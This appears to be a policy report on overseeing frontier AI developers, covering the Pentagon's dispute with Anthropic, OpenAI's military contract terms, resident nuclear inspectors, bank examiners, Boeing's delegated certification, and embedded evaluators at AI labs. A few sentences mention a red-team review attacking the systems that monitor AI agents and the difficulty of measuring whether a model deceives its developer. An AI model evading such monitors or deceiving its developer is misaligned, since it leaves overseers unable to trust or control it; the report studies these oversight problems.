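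Even compulsory testing would not necessarily give CAISI a veto. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a federal framework that would require an evaluation before release. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that the evaluator could not block deployment, and that a developer could ship its model if CAISI missed a deadline. An understaffed agency would miss many deadlines. Eight days later, Anthropic published a rival proposal that would let the government block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed.

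#### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord on how the companies would police themselves. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), but it is voluntary and has no legal force. It may still be useful, because if a company promises to hire an outside auditor and doesn't, reporters can find that out without access to its models. It is much harder for them to find out whether its internal controls work.

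#### Purchase contracts

Of the four instruments, only the purchase contract reliably creates duties that a court will enforce. An agency that buys a model can ask for incident reports, testing before each update or access for its own inspectors, and withhold payment until it gets them.

Purchase contracts also expose developers to liability under the False Claims Act. A contractor that knowingly makes a false claim for payment owes the government three times what the government lost, plus penalties. The act can cover a company that lies about meeting a contract term, if the term matters to the government's decision to pay. An employee who knows about the lie can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. The Justice Department has already used the act against contractors that misrepresented their cybersecurity. If a developer had to certify its safety testing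 with every invoice, its own engineers could sue over a false certification, and they are the people most likely to know about one. If the work is classified, though, the state-secrets privilege could block such a suit.

### The Pentagon dispute

The best-documented dispute over an AI contract concerns limits that a developer placed on the government. It is still good evidence about using contracts to bind developers, because it shows how both sides behave when a safety term becomes inconvenient.

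Most of the facts come from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which quotes emails and memoranda from both sides. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for military customers was looser than its commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

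That autumn the department told Anthropic to remove the restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails that Claude wasn't reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself. He also argued that existing laws were written without anticipating what AI could do with data about Americans.

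The department held that elected leaders and their appointees decide, within the law, how the military fights. Pete Hegseth, the secretary, ordered in January 2026 that every AI contract include an "any lawful use" clause. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, recalled Anthropic's leaders saying in a meeting that the department could call them in real time to ask for an exception. Anthropic presumably meant this as flexibility, but a commander might reasonably not want to call a software supplier during an operation.

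On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to drop its restrictions on Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that excludes a supplier from sensitive systems, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Anthropic received the formal designation letter on 4 March. That same day, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

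#### What the courts decided

The government had used two statutes, so there were two cases.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a hearing. The statute before her concerned the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage a system, and she found no real evidence that Anthropic would. The department's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum, which mainly claimed that Anthropic could interfere with Claude after delivering it. The department's lawyers had backed away from that claim. The department was still free to choose another supplier. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* reported that when Lin first paused the ban in March, she wrote that the department "could just stop using Claude".

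The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit ruled for the government, two to one, on 25 September. The other statute covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted training Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulation, even without a bad motive. The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but the definition depended on what the company did, not why. The ruling covers only Defense Department work. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as such a risk, as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation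 of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

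The department demanded new terms and punished the company for refusing them. It never claimed a right to ignore the two restrictions while they were in force, and neither case was about a breach of contract. The dispute therefore shows a lot about bargaining but almost nothing about whether a court would enforce a usage limit against an army.

The appeals court's reasoning creates a problem for anyone who wants to back up a contract with technical safeguards. Training a model to refuse a forbidden use makes the contract's ban much harder to ignore than a clause alone. Under this ruling, that training can itself be grounds for exclusion if the buyer objects. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the power to exclude may extend to other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what the government needs.

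### OpenAI's terms

On the day of the ban, OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department for classified networks. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three prohibited uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. The contract language that OpenAI quotes as relevant is weaker than this list.

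The contract allows "all lawful purposes". It bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The first version also ruled out "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information, but tied that limit to existing legal authorities. An amendment three days later improved on this by covering commercially purchased data, a large gap in American privacy law, but it applies only to intentional or deliberate surveillance. The department also affirmed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement.

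OpenAI says the contract ties its limits to current laws and policies, so later changes wouldn't loosen them. The published text supports this for the department's directive on autonomous weapons, which it cites by date. The support is less clear elsewhere, because phrases like "applicable law" and "Department policy" would normally cover the rules as they change. An unpublished clause may resolve this.

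OpenAI relies more on how it delivers the model. It runs the system in the cloud, with safeguards it controls and can update, and never installs it on devices such as drones. Cleared OpenAI engineers work with the government, and cleared safety researchers are also involved. If the department broke the terms, OpenAI could terminate the contract. Doing so became less attractive in February, when Trump threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful during the six months agencies were given to stop using Claude.

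The government called Anthropic a possible saboteur, even though Anthropic could not see, change or switch off the models it had delivered. It gave a contract to OpenAI, which kept continuous control over a live system and so has far more opportunity to interfere. The difference seems to lie in what each company would sign, since OpenAI's greater control over its technology would make it the bigger sabotage risk.

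### Who could detect a breach?

Anthropic had almost no chance of detecting a breach of its military usage policy, which the district court called "a purely contractual limit". The company couldn't read the department's prompts or see the risk scores that a monitor in Claude Gov gave them. Asking questions was risky too. An Anthropic executive had apparently spoken to a software vendor about Claude's use in a military operation, and Michael counted this against the company in his memorandum, although Amodei had confirmed that Anthropic did not object to the use.

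OpenAI is better placed to detect prohibited uses, because the prompts pass through its own safeguards. A classifier might catch a request to pick targets, but it would have more trouble with surveillance, which can consist of thousands of ordinary requests to summarise a file or match two names. Whether those requests amount to a prohibited programme depends on who the people named in them are and what the agency does with the answers, and OpenAI may not know either. Its cleared staff could learn more by working alongside the users, but they couldn't tell the public what they learned, and OpenAI might hesitate to accuse an important customer.

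When the developer makes the promise, the agency has to check whether it is kept. An agency that has bought a model can check the version it receives. According to the district court's order, the department and outside cloud providers test each new Claude model before the department approves it for use. But an agency learns much less about what the developer does with the models on its own premises unless the contract lets someone in to inspect.

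### When breaking a promise pays

A simple calculation shows why detection and remedies have to go together. All the figures here are invented.

Suppose that a developer has promised not to release a model until outside testers finish their work. Releasing it early would gain the company $2 billion. The contract caps its liability at $50 million, and the chance that anyone detects the breach and proves it is 20%. The expected penalty is

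0.2 × $50 million = $10 million

A company that cared only about money would release the model. In general, breaching a contract is profitable whenever the gain exceeds the liability multiplied by the probability of detection.

| Terms | Expected penalty | Is it below the $2 billion gain? |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million cap, 20% detection | $10 million | Yes |
| Same cap, but inspectors raise detection to 90% | $45 million | Yes |
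| Developer must hand over its whole gain, 20% detection | $400 million | Yes |
| $2.5 billion liability, 90% detection | $2.25 billion | No |

Inspectors achieve very little here while liability is capped. Removing the cap isn't enough either, because with a 20% chance of detection, liability would have to exceed $10 billion to deter the company. Even having to hand over the entire gain doesn't deter the company unless detection is certain, because it keeps everything whenever it isn't caught.

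A clause allowing a quick court order reduces the payment needed to deter a breach, because it shrinks the developer's gain. Suppose that detection is 90% likely and that an order then stops the release early enough to limit the gain to $100 million. The developer's expected gain falls to 0.1 × $2 billion + 0.9 × $100 million, or $290 million. An agreed payment of $350 million would be enough to deter it, because the expected payment would be 90% of that, or $315 million. A court is also more likely to accept a payment of that size as a fair estimate of loss than one of $2.5 billion.

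The developer could put the $350 million in escrow before the work began. If the money were returned only after an outside evaluator confirmed that testing was complete, the burden of proof would fall on the developer. This is probably the most useful clause, though it gives the evaluator a great deal of power and the developer a strong reason to want a friendly one.

Real companies also care about their reputation and about keeping their staff, so the calculation exaggerates the temptation. But the sums in existing arrangements are small. Anthropic's agreement with the department was worth at most about $100 million a year, or about 0.5% of its revenue, which was running at close to $20 billion a year by Gallagher's figure. The government's main leverage was the blacklisting, which lay outside the contract. Anthropic told the court that the blacklisting might lose it contracts worth hundreds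 of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### The case for contracts, and the objections

Contracts are quick to make and change. OpenAI and the department published an agreement within a day of reaching it and amended it within the week. Illinois's audit duty, by contrast, is already law but doesn't begin until 2028.

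Contracts can also be specific. Khan complains that OpenAI's proposed federal framework never defines "severe risk", although several of its duties depend on the term, and that nobody would rule on disputed redactions. A contract with one developer can name the tests, the number of days and the person who settles disputes, and the parties can revise it when the technology changes. A contract can also cover secret work. The department gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months, so the two could write and enforce terms for systems that a state regulator isn't allowed to know about.

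Unequal bargaining power is the most serious objection. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. If one company insists on a safety term, the buyer can go to a competitor, and after the appeals court's ruling the buyer may also be able to exclude the company from defence work. Varona's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (2026) reports Anthropic's argument that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that contractors who rely on Anthropic's models now risk breaching their own contracts.

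One reply is to offer every developer the same terms, so that none loses business by accepting them. OpenAI says it asked for this. Another is that a government with so much leverage could use it to demand more safety. This can work. In October 2025, when OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to oppose its restructuring, it gave them written safety commitments. But the current Pentagon has used its leverage to remove limits.

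The terms are also often secret. The public has seen only the passages of OpenAI's contract that the company chose to quote. Mowshowitz, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, notes that outsiders don't know how much Anthropic's original protections depended on the contract and how much on a good working relationship and the company's ability to withdraw. Some secrecy is unavoidable, but publishing a general safety clause would rarely reveal a military operation. The parties could publish those clauses in full, keep operational details in a classified annex and give both to congressional committees.

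Agencies also have a conflict of interest in enforcing these contracts. An agency that buys a model wants it to be capable, cheap and available on time, and the military wants fewer refusals, so the agency might not enforce a safety term that would delay delivery. To let someone else enforce the term, the contract could name CAISI or an attorney general as a beneficiary with the right to seek a court order. An inspector general could check the agency's own conduct.

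Finally, contracts end. Anthropic's contract with the government was for two years, and the government decided to leave after about seven months. Some duties can outlast a contract, such as keeping test records or reporting a fault discovered later, if the parties agree to this. Renewal also gives both sides a regular chance to update the terms. But a developer that doesn't need the government's money can decline to sign, and then only a statute can bind it.

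## Inspectors stationed inside firms: nuclear plants, banks and aircraft makers

A statute can let a regulator keep its own staff inside a company for years, as well as demand documents. American officials have been stationed at nuclear plants since the 1970s and at the largest banks for decades. There have been some bad failures in that time, followed by official investigations.

### The parts of supervision

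Supervision is continuous oversight of a firm by officials who can see non-public information and require changes. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Wills reduces it to powers to gather information and discretion to act on it. A supervisor can ask to see something without first suspecting a violation. When she finds a problem, she can choose between informal advice, a formal demand and a penalty.

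People often picture an official with a desk in the company's office. That is only one of four parts, and a regulator can have some of them without the others:

- Physical presence means that the overseer works on the firm's premises.
- Continuous attention means that the same people follow the firm all year, instead of arriving for an annual inspection.
- Rights to information let the overseer see things the firm would rather not volunteer.
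- Discretion to require changes lets her act on a worrying pattern that no rule anticipated.

British bank supervisors work mostly from their own offices but have extensive legal powers. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board stations representatives at weapons plants, but it can't order anyone to stop work. An outside evaluator may have a desk and a login at an AI company and still see only what the developer agrees to show.

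### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects civil nuclear plants in the United States. Its predecessor began a trial of on-site inspectors in 1974, and the NRC sent the first 20 permanent inspectors to plants in 1978. The programme grew quickly after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and by 1981 every operating site had inspectors, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*.

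There are now about 150 resident inspectors, including some at fuel factories and construction sites. The NRC describes their daily work as visiting the control room, reading operators' logs, watching tests and repairs, and checking that the plant has fixed the problems it recorded. They also ask employees about safety concerns. The NRC's inspection manual, *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026), assigns two residents to a site with one or two reactors and three to a site with three. Inspectors must spend at least 50 hours a year at each site on nights, weekends or holidays, and they should avoid a predictable schedule.

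Resident inspectors can't close a plant themselves. They raise problems with its operators and report to a regional office, and the NRC can then fine the owner or order it to change or stop operations. The NRC very rarely orders a shutdown. GAO found that in the 28 years to 2004, the agency had shut down only one operating plant, after discovering in 1987 that control room staff were asleep on duty.

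Inspectors usually live near the plant, so the NRC has worried about their objectivity from the beginning. It discourages them from joining social activities with plant employees and makes them disclose existing relationships. The NRC's *Fuel Cycle Resident Inspection Program* (2026) also requires resident inspectors at certain fuel factories to spend at least a week each year inspecting somewhere else.

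The main protection is a limit on how long an inspector can stay at one site. In September 2025 the commission raised the limit from seven years to ten because it was struggling to fill the posts (Safford (2025), *Staff Requirements*). Christopher Hanson, then a commissioner, had supported the change because the old limit forced inspectors to move home at least every seven years (Hanson (2025), *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042*). Frequent moves keep inspectors independent but drive away experienced people.

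### Davis-Besse

In March 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, found a hole the size of a pineapple in the lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through cracked nozzles and eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining held back the pressurised water. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) preliminary estimate was that the plant could have run for another 2 to 13 months before the lid failed.

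The corrosion had gone undetected for at least four years while NRC inspectors worked at the plant. They had plenty of signs of it, according to GAO's 2004 investigation:

- Unexplained leakage from the cooling system was 0.06 gallons a minute or less until mid-1998. It stayed at 0.15 to 0.25 gallons even after the owner, FirstEnergy, repaired a faulty valve.
- Staff had to clean boric acid out of the building's air coolers 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. Before that the coolers had seldom needed cleaning.
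- Filters on the radiation monitors normally lasted a month. They clogged hundreds of times in four years, and some contained rust.
- A FirstEnergy official said that in 2000 he showed one of the residents a report with photographs of rust-coloured acid on the reactor lid.

The resident inspector didn't remember the photographs, but he said he wouldn't have considered the condition significant at the time. He and his colleague assumed that FirstEnergy would clean the lid before restarting the reactor. FirstEnergy recorded the cleaning as complete, but it hadn't finished.

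So the inspectors had access to nearly everything they needed but didn't know what it meant. The safety limit for unexplained leakage was one gallon a minute, and a leak at a quarter of that didn't seem urgent. The NRC had warned plants about boric acid since 1988, but the regional inspector who oversaw the work on the lid in 2000 told investigators he didn't know about the warnings. Specialists who might have recognised the danger never heard about the symptoms, because staff passed on only what they already thought was important. The agency also regarded Davis-Besse as a good performer and gave it less attention than other plants. Its own task force concluded that the damage was preventable, and blamed the owner, the industry and the agency's failure to put together what it knew (NRC's *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*).

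The NRC was also slow to use its powers. In 2001, after inspections found dangerous cracks at a similar plant, it asked owners of the most vulnerable reactors to check their nozzles by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until its planned shutdown at the end of March. The NRC drafted an order to close the plant in December, then compromised on mid-February. GAO's consultants found that the agency's own estimate put the risk of an accident above the level it generally accepted.

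GAO recommended that the NRC look for early signs of declining safety in how a company runs its plant. The NRC refused, saying this would involve it in managing the plant. In its current manual, the NRC still tells inspectors not to track findings they judge minor, although they may include them in a twice-yearly review. That saves time, but at Davis-Besse each symptom looked minor by itself.

Resident inspectors may still be useful. An NRC employee told CNN that inspectors had found significant safety problems that the plants had missed. In March 2026, citing the industry's consistently strong performance, the agency announced changes that would cut routine inspection hours by an estimated 38% while keeping at least two residents at each operating plant (NRC, 2026). A good safety record is a reasonable argument for fewer inspections, but not a conclusive one, because Davis-Besse had a good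 record too.

### Examiners inside banks

Bank supervisors generally have more discretion than nuclear inspectors, because a bank can be heading for collapse without breaking a rule. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had a team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest American banking groups. Such teams read the bank's internal reports, some of them daily, meet its managers and periodically examine one subject in depth. If they find a weakness, they can confidentially demand that the bank fix it, lower the bank's rating or begin a formal enforcement action.

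Continuous bank supervision was itself a reform. In 1997 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York hired David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to study its examinations. He recommended continuous monitoring instead of a single exam at the end of the year, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014). Beim (2014) told the Senate that the bank's president invited him back in 2009, after the financial crisis, for a new study.

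Beim's confidential report said that some examiners had offices in the banks they supervised but lacked the initiative to act on what they saw. Many were "reluctant to press changes on the supervised banks" (quoted in CU Times' *Fed to Blame for 2008 Financial Crisis*, 2014). Examiners depended on good relationships with bankers to do their work, and often believed that avoiding confrontation helped (Bloomberg News' *Plan to Stop Banks From Seducing Regulators Dies Under Trump*). One supervisor described his own experience in terms of "regulatory capture", in which an overseer drifts towards serving the firm it oversees.

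After a few years, the bank's way of seeing a risk may seem like common sense to the examiner, even if nobody has offered her money or a job. She needs the bankers' help to find her way around an enormous company, so she tries to stay on good terms with them. She also hears their explanations every day, and the people who would suffer from a crisis aren't there to give theirs.

But Beim also found serious problems at the New York Fed itself. Managers sought consensus and used layers of review that watered down findings, and examiners feared contradicting their superiors, according to Common Dreams' *Inside New York Fed* (2014). Examiners were demoralised when a bank complained about them and their own managers didn't support them. Moving examiners out of the banks wouldn't have fixed any of this. New York Fed staff told Beim a great deal, which suggests that many examiners knew what was wrong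 but lacked backing.

#### Silicon Valley Bank

According to the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of the failure of Silicon Valley Bank, led by its vice chair Michael Barr, supervisors found many of the bank's problems but acted too slowly. The bank had roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. It had invested heavily in long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose, and most of its deposits were too large for government insurance to cover fully. Customers therefore had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

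When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. In late 2021 supervisors had criticised its preparations for a sudden loss of deposits, and in 2022 they had criticised its management. They were working on an agreement that would require the bank to fix its risk management, and they planned to lower its rating for interest-rate risk. They had finished neither when customers withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March 2023 and asked for another $100 billion the next day.

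The review concluded that supervisors hadn't fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses as it grew, and hadn't done enough to make it fix the ones they found. Staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more evidence before drawing conclusions. Barr attributed much of this to a change of policy under his predecessor. Michelle Bowman, another Federal Reserve governor, objected that a single board member had produced the review, and called for an independent review. The timeline is much less open to dispute. Over a year after their first serious warnings, the supervisors still hadn't forced the bank to solve the problem, even though they had information rights and legal powers.

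### Boeing's own inspectors

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies that new aircraft designs are safe, but it has never had enough engineers to check everything itself. The law lets it delegate some of the work to people outside the agency. Since 2009, a standing authorisation has let Boeing employees approve parts of the company's designs on the FAA's behalf. At the time of the 737 MAX crashes, roughly 1,500 Boeing employees worked under this arrangement, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

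Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and one in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from one sensor activated MCAS, a flight-control program that repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing first described MCAS to the FAA as a limited addition to an existing system. During development, Boeing made the program much more powerful and extended it to low-speed flight. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2021 that FAA engineers had never fully understood how MCAS worked.

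The FAA had also delegated most of the checking to Boeing. It initially delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans, and by late 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

A House of Representatives committee found in 2020 that Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA had several times failed to tell the agency important facts they knew. In a 2012 simulator test, for example, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the aircraft's tail moved without a command, and he judged the result catastrophic. Some of the representatives knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had experienced undue pressure.

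Delegating oversight to a firm's own staff is quite different from placing outsiders inside the firm, although both put an overseer close to the work. Boeing's representatives understood its aircraft better than most FAA engineers did, but Boeing paid them, promoted them and set their deadlines. A resident inspector at a nuclear plant may become too friendly with its managers, but they can't fire her. An AI law that let OpenAI's safety team certify the company's models for the government would follow the Boeing arrangement. METR's team at Anthropic is made up of outsiders, but they lack a regulator's powers.

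Outsiders wouldn't necessarily have prevented the second crash. After the first one, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed MCAS. The agency still let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix.

Congress restricted the system in 2020. The FAA must now approve the Boeing employees who act on its behalf, and Boeing's managers may not interfere with their work. When a panel blew off a new 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, the FAA sent more of its own inspectors to the factory floor. The agency's head, Michael Whitaker, told the Senate that it had been too hands-off and too focused on auditing paperwork.

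### Proposals for AI developers

Wills proposes a law that would bar companies from training models above a certain amount of computing power unless they submitted to supervision. Supervisors would begin with regular reports on each developer's activities, tests and safety measures. They could then ask for more information about anything that worried them, and observe internal meetings. At first they might mainly spread good safety practices between companies. If they later found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes or revoke a developer's licence.

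Such a law would cover the period before release, when most existing rules are weakest. Supervisors could learn about new capabilities before the public did, and see how a company was using its own models. They would also be harder to prepare for than an annual audit, because a developer couldn't know in advance what they would ask. The government could give each company its own team, because frontier AI, unlike the food industry, has few companies.

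Supervisors would not need permanent desks at the company for all of this, since they could read reports and hold meetings from their own offices. A nuclear inspector has to walk around the plant to see rust, but most of an AI company's evidence is on computers. Security is the better argument for working on site, since officials then don't need their own copies of the model weights.

The policy writer Anton Leicht, in an essay from September 2026, wants close and continuous oversight but doesn't want officials to do it. A few people from an independent organisation would join the company's internal chat, read its logs, talk to its executives and have a direct line to the government. He gives four reasons for choosing outside evaluators:

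- The US government doesn't have enough people with the right expertise.
- Several agencies are competing to run AI policy, and expertise built up in one of them could go to waste if another wins.
- Evaluators already know the developers' staff and culture. If intelligence officials joined a chat channel, he expects that it would go quiet.
- Putting officials inside private companies is too intrusive. He compares it to the Chinese Communist Party's practice of placing its people in businesses.

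The evaluators would have no authority of their own. They would report what they saw, and the government would decide whether to intervene. Leicht would prefer a statute, but he doubts that Congress will act soon enough, so he would have the White House start by telling developers what it wants. He calls this objectionable.

Leicht's plan divides supervision between two organisations. Evaluators would watch from inside the firms, and officials would keep the power to require changes. This makes good use of scarce experts, but someone has to recognise which observations to pass on, and an official has to understand them quickly. The NRC failed to do this even within a single agency. The plan also depends heavily on a White House that wants to hear bad news about American AI companies.

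### How well does the comparison hold?

Nuclear inspectors and bank examiners use accepted measures. A reactor's leak rate has a legal limit, and a bank's capital has a required minimum. No comparable measure exists for how likely a model is to deceive its developer. Supporters of supervision reply that this makes discretion more useful, because Congress can't write good detailed rules for something nobody can measure.

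The reply is persuasive about gathering information but less so about forcing changes, because a developer could dispute almost any finding, and the supervisors at Silicon Valley Bank hesitated even with much better measures. AI supervisors should probably start with the company's controls, where they can prove a failure more easily. Davis-Besse also shows the risk of relying too much on numbers, since inspectors there treated a leak reading below the limit as a reason to stop asking questions.

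Staff numbers are more encouraging. If six developers each had a team of 15 to 20 supervisors, the size of the Federal Reserve's in 2014, the government would need 90 to 120 people. That is fewer than the NRC's resident inspectors, although it is equal to more than half of CAISI's current staff. Each team would still see only a small sample of the company's work. NRC inspectors also see only a small sample, even though nuclear plants change much more slowly than AI companies.

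Finding those people would be hard, because developers pay far more than governments. Wills suggests that some people would accept lower pay in exchange for public service and real decision-making power. But the NRC has trouble filling posts even though it offers an established career path. Seven of its resident offices fell below 90% staffing in 2025, according to an NRC report on the programme. Not all supervisors have to be AI researchers, since checking permissions and incident records requires experience in security and auditing.

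The strongest argument for continuous supervision is the pace of change, since an annual inspection could miss a model's whole working life. That pace is also its hardest problem. Noticing a problem promptly achieves little if the agency then spends a year drafting an agreement, as the Federal Reserve did, because a developer might train, use and replace several models in that time. An AI supervisor would need the power to pause a particular activity for a few days, subject to rapid review by someone more senior.

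### Capture and abuse

Leicht accepts that evaluators who get on well with developers may also be too gentle with them. He thinks the problem is worst now, while companies choose whether to admit evaluators, and that a government mandate would let evaluators be more adversarial. He is partly right, because evaluators who can't lose their access have less to fear from asking awkward questions. But the New York Fed's examiners were deferential despite having a legal mandate and strong powers. Even with a mandate, evaluators would still be on friendly daily terms with the company's staff and depend on them for explanations.

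Regulators have developed partial remedies, such as rotating staff between firms, making them wait before taking a job with a firm they supervised, and comparing how several firms handle the same problem. Rotation would be awkward in AI, because a supervisor who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic would take her knowledge of OpenAI's secrets with her. She would need strict confidentiality duties, and probably a gap between assignments. But she would also know what OpenAI's controls looked like, which would make weak controls at Anthropic much easier to recognise.

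The opposite danger is that supervisors use their discretion to bully a company. Wills lists arbitrary or biased decisions among the drawbacks of supervision, along with excessive caution that holds back useful products. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that this is a real risk. Leicht proposes keeping independent evaluators between officials and the company, but this offers little protection if the White House can still threaten the company by phone. Requiring written reasons for each demand and allowing a quick appeal to a court would protect developers better, though it would slow supervision somewhat.

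A second team outside the company would help with both capture and missed warnings. It could read the embedded team's raw notes, including those that seemed trivial, and ask why nobody had followed them up. At Davis-Besse, a corrosion specialist might have needed only the leak rates and cleaning records to recognize the problem. At the New York Fed, a second team that reported to someone other than the examiners' managers would have made it harder to weaken a finding unnoticed.

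## Embedded evaluators at AI companies: access and publication terms

Embedded evaluators work inside an AI developer much as its employees do. Unlike nuclear inspectors and bank examiners, who get their access from a statute, they get whatever access the developer agrees to give. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to admit evaluators on this basis, then spent weeks negotiating over what the evaluators could publish.

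### How embedding differs from other checks

A pre-release test covers one model for a few days or weeks. SecureBio, for example, had four days to test Astra. A periodic audit compares a company with a standard at set intervals. A time-limited review can go much deeper, but it usually covers one subject. In March 2026, METR published the results of a three-week review in which one of its staff attacked some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. A company's internal auditors may see more than any of these outsiders, but they work for the company, which decides what happens to their findings.

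Embedded evaluators have time to learn what to ask about. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after noticing gaps in the data, according to The Indian Express. A team that already knew how OpenAI stored its transcripts would probably have noticed the gaps sooner.

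Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to express how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system, while at higher levels they rely less on the company's word and examine the whole organisation. AAL-1 was the best existing practice in January 2026, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for all frontier AI. AAL-2 requires more non-public information and an assessment of risks across the company, and is the near-term goal for the leading developers. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

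An audit's level depends on its access and scope more than on its name, so the last column here is only approximate:

| Arrangement | What it can establish | Likely level |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-release test | What one model did under the test conditions | AAL-1 at most |
| Periodic audit | Whether the company met a standard during the period checked | AAL-1 or AAL-2 |
| Time-limited review with deep access | The answer to a specific question, with less reliance on the company's account | Close to AAL-2, on that question only |
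| Embedded evaluation | Whether the company's practice matches its policy over months, and what changes between models | AAL-2, if the access is broad enough |
| Internal audit | Possibly more than all the others, but outsiders have to take the company's word for it | None, since the levels describe outside audits |

Even a very good embedded team couldn't rule out deception, because it sees the company through the company's own computers. But it is harder to mislead someone who spends months in the office than someone who visits for a week. Brundage and colleagues also want an audit's conclusions to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true. An embedded evaluator is well placed to notice such changes, for example when engineers replace a monitor the evaluator has tested.

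Some evaluators would not call this work auditing. METR's earlier post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, explained that the organisation hadn't meant to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight.

### The September promises

In his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that each frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check that the company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models. Amodei called this the key step for verifying any promise to slow AI development, and committed Anthropic to it whether or not others followed. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the commitment.

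Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI that day. The companies also made promises about publication. Amodei wrote that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later.

Anthropic then named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, before settling what Faculty could see or how it would report. Faculty's planned work includes model evaluations and adversarial testing. Accenture is also a large commercial partner of Anthropic. In December 2025 Anthropic announced a joint business group with the consultancy and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude.

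On 18 September more than 100 researchers and practitioners signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Their conditions include:

- Evaluators keep full editorial control, and have no other significant commercial business with the developer.
- Each developer admits several organisations with different expertise, and lets them disclose where they disagree.
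- Evaluators get the access of senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff.
- Evaluators can speak directly to the company's board.
- The developer may redact findings only through a time-limited process, to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customer information, privacy, security or public safety.
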